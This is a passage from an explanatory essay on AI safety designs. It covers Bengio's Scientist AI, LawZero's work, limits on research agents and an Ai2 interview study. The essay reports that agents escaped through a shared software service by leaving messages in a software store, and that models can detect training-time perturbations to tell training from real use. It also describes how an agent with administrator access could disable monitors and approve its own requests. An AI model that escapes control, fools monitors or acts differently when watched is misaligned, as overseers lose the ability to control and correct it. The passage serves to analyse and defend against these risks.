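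Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. If a single mistake, such as treating flattery as harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors made that mistake, then 1% would be dangerous. Neural networks often make many errors for one shared reason. Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate of rarity can fail if training barely penalizes the kind of errors that cause harm. They also accept that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice, and that experiments could show that R is large but could not by themselves certify that it is small.

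The theorem measures danger by what an honest reasoner could infer from the data. If the data contain no hint that a compound damages the heart, the predictor may honestly rate the compound as safe. Small risks can also accumulate over many answers. If each of 100 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 5%, and the effects multiplied, the final odds would be about 130 times the initial odds, even though every answer had passed a 6% threshold. Bengio and colleagues list this accumulation as a problem that a real system would have to handle separately.

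### Objections to Scientist AI

To predict a grandmaster's next move, a program has to work out which moves are good. A system that could predict scientists, companies and armies might likewise have to plan internally, and that planning could influence its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can model somebody's plans without adopting them, just as a historian can explain a general's strategy without sharing the general's goals. A hidden planner would also have to distort many estimates of harm in a consistent way, which would usually make the predictor less accurate. They want the system's reasons written in plain language so that people can check them for signs of hidden planning.

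This reply is fairly convincing about goals that come from pursuing a reward, since the training doesn't reward outcomes, but less so about a planner that the system developed for another purpose, such as predicting people. Bengio and colleagues admit that a neural network might contain beliefs it can't put into words, so reading its stated reasons would not reveal everything. Someone could also ask an honest predictor which plan would work best, and Yudkowsky's point that a plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out would still apply.

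Suppose the chemist asks which experiment to run, runs it, reports the result and asks again, 200 times. She and the predictor together pursue the drug as persistently as an agent would. The design removes a hidden goal, because the goal is hers, and she can stop. If she replaces herself with a script that carries out every answer, the goal is still hers, but nobody is there to notice if she wrote it badly. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, and they say that technical measures will not be enough without laws. Their safety case does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, although most companies may want such agents.

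It is harder to settle by argument whether Scientist AI can compete. Companies have made much of their recent progress by rewarding models for solving problems with checkable answers. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that this approach helped raise the best score on one test of software engineering from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. A model can be rewarded for calculating the right answer without affecting the outside world, so Scientist AI could perhaps use some similar methods. But its safety case rules out training the predictor through its own interactions with the world and rewarding the results.

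Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor doesn't have to do everything. Separate code can search databases and run simulations, and a learned component can choose which tool to use if it is judged by how accurate the resulting prediction is. This design would cover much of what the chemist needs. It may not teach the system to recover when a long project goes wrong, which is the skill Soares thought hard problems required.

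### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit institute in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Companies were set to spend $540 billion, about 18,000 times as much, on the race to superintelligence in 2026. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms.

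The institute's main result since then is the July 2026 safety case, a mathematical argument about a system that does not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabeling of the training data has to achieve but do not give a completed algorithm for it. They also leave several tests for later, including one of whether the system can distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true" on subjects where it has seen few confirmed facts.

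LawZero has also published an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models read one sentence in a text, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could often answer perfectly. Developers sometimes make similar disturbances during training, so a model might be able to use them to tell training from real use. The experiment is useful evidence about the kind of model LawZero wants to replace, but it doesn't show whether the replacement would work.

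Bengio told TIME that people don't need agents to get the benefits of AI. A year later, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) described extending the predictor to agents as a current research direction. The two positions are compatible, since LawZero wants to make agents safer if companies are going to build them anyway, but this research direction suggests that LawZero expects demand for agents to continue. Its first practical product may be a guardrail that checks other companies' agents. LawZero planned to make the guardrail by adapting an existing model while it worked on the full design.

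A guardrail doesn't avoid the problem of competition either. TRT World reported that Bengio said a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so LawZero would have to keep up with the companies whose agents it checked. That would be easier if those companies slowed down, as Bengio urged in a CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

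### Restricting an ordinary agent

A chemist cannot use a Scientist AI today, but she can restrict an agent she already has. Bengio and colleagues suggested several partial limits in 2025, including narrower knowledge, shorter plans, fewer permitted actions and a check on what the agent proposes. Each limit addresses a different danger and slows different research.

| Limit | Danger it mainly reduces | Research it mainly slows | Main weakness |
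|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow knowledge | Harm that requires skills outside the task, such as hacking or persuasion | Work that combines several fields | Several narrow agents can work together |
| Short planning | Schemes that take a long time to pay off | Long experiments and preparation | An agent can do damage quickly or leave notes for a successor |
| Few permissions | Direct harm to outside systems and people | Work that needs new suppliers, data or software | The limits can leak, and people may act on bad advice |
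| Approval of consequential steps | Serious mistakes that a person can recognize | Fast work with many such steps | The reviewer may not understand the step |

Limiting a system's knowledge does little harm to its performance when somebody has already defined the problem. Knowing how to write persuasively would not have improved AlphaFold's protein predictions. But the chemist's agent may have to notice that a paper about skin scars suggests a treatment for lungs, and a system trained only on lung chemistry would miss the connection. Developers can narrow a system by training it on limited data or by copying one skill from a general model into a smaller one. Telling a general model to discuss only chemistry is a much weaker restriction, because the model still has its other knowledge.

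Short planning horizons discourage slow but useful experiments. Suppose an agent values a result 30% less for each day it has to wait. The result of a 14-day experiment is then worth less than 1% of its full value, so the agent would prefer a result tomorrow that was only a hundredth as useful. This would discourage it from stealing money for a scheme that paid off next month, but also from growing cells for two weeks. The chemist could do the long-term planning herself and give the agent one short task at a time, which brings back much of Drexler's design, with her as the overseer.

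Permissions can be more precise than turning the internet on or off. The chemist could give her agent an offline copy of the scientific literature and let it order up to $500 of tests a day from one laboratory. This would prevent it from contacting strangers or renting computers, but also from using a new database until she added it. Somebody has to enforce such limits outside the agent. The July attack shows why, since the agents escaped through a shared service that was only supposed to supply them with software. Permissions also don't prevent the agent from reporting a false result, which the chemist may believe and act on herself.

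The main design question for approval is which steps count as consequential. Spending money, touching living cells and contacting outsiders are sensible choices, and the earlier arithmetic on human delay suggests that requiring approval for these few steps would add little delay in biology. But some harmful steps fall outside these categories. The July agents began by leaving messages in a software store, which probably nobody would have listed as a step needing approval.

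Another AI could review every step and pass on the suspicious ones, but most of its alarms might be false. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, one of them is dangerous, and the reviewer flags 90% of dangerous steps and 1% of harmless ones. A person would have to examine about 100 harmless steps and, 90% of the time, the dangerous one. After approving dozens of harmless steps in a row, people may stop reading carefully. People who investigate an alarm may also misjudge it, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

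The limits are stronger together, as long as they don't share a weakness. If three independent limits each stopped nine out of ten harmful actions, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But an agent that gained administrator access to the computer enforcing the permissions might also be able to switch off the monitor and approve its own requests. Running each check on a separate system would take some money and setup time but wouldn't slow down the chemist's experiments much.

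### What scientists want to control

In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which builds AI models and research tools, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. The interviews covered where the researchers would welcome agents, what they thought could go wrong and what safeguards they would need.

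Many wanted to hand over time-consuming work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and doing repetitive paperwork, but they still wanted to be able to check it. Several said they compared AI answers with the original papers because a confident summary could contain subtle mistakes or include only studies that supported a favored idea. Ai2 grouped their concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

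Given these concerns, how autonomous an agent may be depends on the project. Someone automating a laboratory procedure needs the agent to respect temperature limits and avoid toxic combinations. For someone studying people, it matters more which files the agent opens, even if it never takes a physical action. Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how they work and how to judge them. It proposes tests that scientists would help design, such as checking whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence or opens files it has no permission to use.

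Seventeen interviews can show that a concern exists but not how common it is. Even if Ai2 had chosen the scientists at random, a concern shared by one scientist in 20 would have about a 42% chance of never coming up. Ai2 instead found them through a network from its earlier survey work, so they may be more interested in AI than most scientists. It also asked them specifically about responsible development, which probably brought out more worries than a general conversation would have. Scientists who say they check every source may also check fewer when a deadline is close.

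Some of the researchers wanted to keep doing work themselves even if an agent could do it correctly. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach to future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing from getting it. Keeping these skills matters for safety as well as for careers, because human approval depends on people who can recognize a bad experiment. A chemist who has never done the work herself would find it much harder to tell when her agent was wrong.
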